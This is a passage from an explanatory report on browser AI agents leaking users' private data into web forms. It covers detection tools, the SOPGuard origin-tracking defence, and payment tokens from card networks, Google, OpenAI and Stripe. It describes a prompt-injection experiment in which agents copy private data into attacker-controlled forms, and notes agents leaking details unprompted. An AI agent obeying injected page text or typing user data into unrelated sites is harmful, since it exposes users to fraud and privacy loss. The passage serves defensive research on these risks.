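The researchers tested the detection on 107 recorded sessions containing 2,189 pieces of private information. The local model's average accuracy was 75.4%. It reached 100% for addresses and financial information but only 72.5% for identity numbers. Checking a page took 6.4 seconds on average, so checking at every step would add about two minutes to a typical 19-step task.

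In a 14-person study, participants rated PrivWeb better at protecting their personal information than a version that showed notices but gave them no control. Thirteen preferred PrivWeb for their own use. The ratings measure how protected people felt, not how much data their agents gave away.

PrivWeb is designed to protect the user from the agent and its developer. It doesn't inspect what the agent sends to a website, so it wouldn't stop the browser from entering a saved card on the newsletter's form, or stop the agent from typing a card number the user had mentioned in the chat.

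PrivWeb could still prevent some leaks indirectly. If it hides the address on a shop's order page, the agent can't later type that address into the newsletter's form. But PrivWeb can't detect text in embedded PDFs, which is a serious gap when people use an agent to copy details from a PDF into a form.

### Tracking where the data came from

A browser can also let the agent read private data but keep a record of where the data came from. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data. The ordinary rule doesn't cover an agent that reads a page on one site and then types what it learned into a page on another.

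In one experiment, agents handled private information on one page and then carried out an ordinary task on a second page containing a prompt injection. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, leaked private data into forms much more often than into public comments. With GPT-5.4 and hand-written injections, it put the requested data into an imitation Google Form in every run for nine of the ten kinds of source page. On an imitation of Reddit, its highest leak rate was 42%. This may be because personal details are more usual in forms. But the attacker also controlled the whole form and only part of the Reddit page, which could explain the difference too.

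When the researchers removed the injected text, agents that moved from one page to the other leaked nothing. The agents in GapLeak leaked private details without any injected text, probably because their forms had fields for those details.

The researchers' defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. When the agent summarises or combines information, a language model determines which sources the agent used, and the result inherits their labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any differ, it pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

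In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in the main tests. It made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer and did not measurably reduce the agent's performance. Attacks designed to corrupt the labels succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks.

The count of zero violations excludes transfers that the user approves. It therefore shows that SOPGuard detected the transfers, but not that real users would have refused them. SOPGuard's prompt names the two origins and warns that data is about to go from one to the other, but this may not be enough for a user to work out what the site will receive.

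SOPGuard would catch an agent copying a home address from a shop's order page into the newsletter's form, because the two sites have different origins. It would not catch a shop's return form collecting billing details from the same shop's account pages if the form and those pages had the same origin.

SOPGuard would also probably miss saved data. It labels only data that derives from a page, so a card number from autofill or the chat would have no label to conflict with the newsletter's origin and could go into the form without a prompt. This follows from the published rule, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

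A browser could fix this by giving saved data a label that matches no website, but it would then ask for approval every time an agent entered a saved address or card, including at legitimate checkouts. To avoid most of those prompts, the browser would need another way to determine which data the task requires.

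## Payment tokens in place of the stored card number

Approval prompts and automatic checks will miss some forms with unnecessary card fields. A payment token, which substitutes for the card number, limits the damage when that happens because its issuer can restrict it to one merchant, amount, period or agent.

A real card number has no such restrictions. Anyone who receives it with the expiry date and security code can try to charge it again at any shop until the card expires or the bank blocks it. The gardening newsletter's operator could use the number months later or sell it.

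### From card to token

Visa explains how to issue a token in its developer guide to Visa Intelligent Commerce, its programme for AI agents. Together with Visa's overview of the programme, it gives this sequence:

1. The user gives their card details to the agent's provider. The provider sends them to Visa, gets a token in return, and doesn't keep the card number for later use.
2. The user's bank may check their identity, for example with a one-time code or through its app.
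3. The user sets up a passkey, a credential on their device that they unlock with a fingerprint, face or screen lock.
4. When the agent has found something to buy, the user approves the purchase with the passkey. The agent then retrieves payment credentials for that amount and merchant.
5. The agent passes the credentials to the shop, either through a direct software connection or by entering them in the shop's ordinary card form.
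6. The shop requests the payment. Visa checks that this request matches the credentials, which must in turn match the user's instruction.

The limits take effect at the last step, authorization. If somebody copies the credentials and tries to charge a larger amount or use them at another shop, the request shouldn't match those limits.

The merchant limit is harder to enforce than the amount limit, because the agent and the shop's bank may identify the same shop differently. Visa writes in its undated overview that a way to link the two identifiers "must be available", which suggests that it was still working on one.

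### Virtual card numbers in autofill

Virtual card numbers, which are older than AI agents, look like ordinary card numbers, so they work in standard card forms. Google introduced them to Chrome's autofill in 2022 for cards from participating US issuers. The user picks the virtual card from the list of suggestions, and the shop never gets the real number. When a charge arrives, the card's issuer or network links it to the real account.

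The user approves filling in the form but doesn't sign anything that states a price. The issuer determines whether the substitute card number works at only one shop, or only once.

Mastercard does not support one-time virtual card numbers as a solution for agents. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard told analysts on its third-quarter 2026 earnings call that payment processors had chosen these numbers as an interim step toward full tokens. Mastercard is not neutral on this question, because it sells its own token service and expects agents to create opportunities for new pricing.

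### Google's payment protocol and auto browse

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 produces mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorized. A card network or bank can then make the payment, since AP2 doesn't move money itself.

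AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. If the user is present, the shop first sends the agent a signed copy of the order. The user then sees both mandates on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no language model may control, and signs them. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against its order. The company that supplies the payment credentials checks the Payment Mandate before releasing them, and the shop's payment processor must check that the credentials are for this order. Both mandates are tied to a cryptographic fingerprint of the order, so an agent can't change the price or the items after the user has signed.

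If the user will be away, they sign a set of constraints in advance. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key, and the same companies check it against the constraints. The agent must not use the constraints for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. But this rule applies to the agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker, so someone else would have to check for reuse.

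It is unclear whether any shop takes live payments through AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify and several retailers, is further along. It gives agents a standard way to find products, fill a basket, pay and track the order. AP2 can add signed approvals to a UCP purchase, but a payment service supplies the token. For example, the payment processor Adyen refers businesses using UCP to its instructions for Google Pay tokens.

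Chrome's auto browse uses UCP for purchases, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. UCP can only help at shops that support it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, reported that 26 sites had adopted it, though that figure may not include many Shopify merchants, whose checkout tools for agents are also built on UCP. At shops without UCP, auto browse presumably has to use the ordinary checkout page and its card form. The newsletter's sign-up isn't a purchase, so UCP wouldn't apply there.

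### The OpenAI and Stripe protocol

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, has the most explicit limits. ChatGPT shows the user the amount and a choice of payment methods, and the user clicks a pay button. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI then sends the card details to the shop's payment provider, along with an "allowance" that specifies:

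- a single use
- the maximum amount and the currency
- the merchant and the checkout session
- an expiry time.

The provider returns a token, which OpenAI forwards to the shop. The shop uses the token to collect the payment through the provider, which can refuse any charge outside the allowance.

Large merchants that store card data in their own secure systems are an exception, because they can receive the card details directly from OpenAI. Under the specification, these details should preferably contain a card network's substitute number, but they may contain the real one. When the real number is sent, the protocol restricts what the merchant should do with the card but doesn't hide the number from the merchant.

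The protocol's first major use, Instant Checkout, didn't last long in its original form. OpenAI launched the feature in September 2025 to let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it a lower priority the following March because it wasn't flexible enough. Purchases inside ChatGPT were to move to merchants' apps, and Shopify's customers would typically pay on the shop's own site, according to Digiday's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts*. OpenAI kept the protocol as the underlying infrastructure, but it is unclear how many payments still use its tokens.

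In November 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network issues a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card details.

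The wallet is live, but only for US adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible card. Neither Pogorelec nor The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports whether the substitute number is limited to one shop or capped at the approved total. Without those limits, the substitute would hide the real card number but protect less against a dishonest shop.

### Visa and Mastercard

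Visa's programme was still at an early stage in late 2026. On 18 November, Visa extended its testing scheme to shops and their payment processors, with more than 140 participants, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*. Visa also lets an agent retrieve insights from the user's past purchases if the user consents. Even if a token limits what the agent knows about the card, the agent could therefore learn more about the card's owner, and that information could also end up in a form.

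Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents before they can make payments. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, describes a token code that fits standard card fields, so an agent can enter it in a shop's existing checkout form. The shop can verify the agent through Web Bot Auth, a method of signing an agent's requests to websites. The accompanying data can include the basket's contents, a spending limit and a validity period. Mastercard aims to let both the shop and the card's issuer see that an agent made the purchase and that the buyer authorized it.

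Agent Pay is in use, including in Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay. But on the same earnings call, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said agent purchases were in their "early days", with volumes growing weekly but not yet significant.

### A $400 watch from a fake shop

Suppose a fake shop offers a watch for $400, and the user approves the purchase with a card that has $5,000 of available credit. The largest possible loss depends on what the shop receives.

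| What the fake shop receives | Most it could charge, before any refund |
|---|---|
| Card number, expiry date and security code | $5,000 |
| Token for this shop only, with no cap | $5,000 |
| Reusable token with a cap of $400 per charge | $5,000, over at least 13 charges |
| Single-use token with a cap of $400 | $400 |

The single-use token reduces the largest loss by $4,600, or 92%. This reduction depends on both the cap and the limit on use, since the shop could charge a reusable token $400 repeatedly. The merchant limit does not change the last row, because the fake shop is the merchant the user approved.

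Limiting a token to one shop matters more if that shop exists only to collect card numbers and can't take payments. Its operators could sell a real card number to other criminals, but the token would be useless to those buyers, and the user would lose nothing.

The merchant limit could also block charges from an impostor. If the agent requested a token for the real Walmart, a charge from a fake Walmart shop like Guardio's shouldn't match the token. But if the agent took the merchant's identity from the fake site, the charge would match and go through.

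The newsletter is free, so the user has no purchase to approve. An agent that could pay only with purchase-specific tokens would therefore have nothing to enter in the form's card field.

### Addresses, approved fraud and card forms

A token replaces only the card details. The fake watch shop would still receive a delivery address, and the newsletter could still collect one through its address boxes. OpenAI's specification has an optional field for sending the billing address with the card.

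Tokens also don't prove that a shop is honest. A fingerprint or a signed mandate shows that the user agreed to pay $400 for a watch, but a fraudulent seller can present an accurate order and never send the watch.

Many shops still accept cards only through a form. Tokens from Visa, Mastercard and ChatGPT Wallet can go into these forms, but the shop's fraud systems may reject the payment or block the agent. In PYMNTS's October 2026 report *Holiday Retail’s AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy*, only 23% of 60 US merchants felt prepared to connect with AI platforms or agent networks. Some retailers don't want agents at all. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its shop, according to The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*.

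If a token fails, the agent or its user may use the stored card instead. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* reports that NatWest and Bank of America were among banks that warned in September 2026 about agents asking for card details and entering them directly into websites. Users seem wary of handing over their cards, since 52.3% of consumers in the PYMNTS report preferred to keep their card outside the AI app and only 14% would let the app store it.

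Shopify's checkout tools for browser agents prevent this fallback by not accepting new card details. According to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, the agent can select a card the buyer has saved in Shop Pay or, at some checkouts, use a Shop Pay approval it has on file. For anything else, the buyer must choose the payment method on the page. But Shopify's standard three-page checkout offers these tools only to buyers who use Shop Pay.

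### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The user may end up losing less than the largest possible charge, because they may get some of the money back. In the United States, this depends partly on whether the law treats the payment as authorized. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that if a consumer gives an agent the credentials for a bank account, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorized, even if the consumer didn't intend them. The rule for credit cards is also broad and arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

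Credit card users can also dispute a purchase if the goods never arrive or aren't as agreed, and in practice the merchant usually bears the loss. Someone who paid the fake shop by credit card could dispute the $400 charge even though they had approved it.

A token mainly prevents the later charges, which the user never approved. Those are the charges the user would have the strongest grounds to dispute, but preventing them saves the user from having to notice them, report them and replace the card. The first $400 is harder to recover if the dispute depends on what the user authorized, because the records that AP2 and ChatGPT Wallet create would show that the user agreed to the purchase. The same records would help a user whose agent bought something other than what the user agreed to.

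American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that eligible customers who use specified agents are covered for charges caused by "AI agent error". This might not include the fake watch, since the agent bought exactly what the user had approved.
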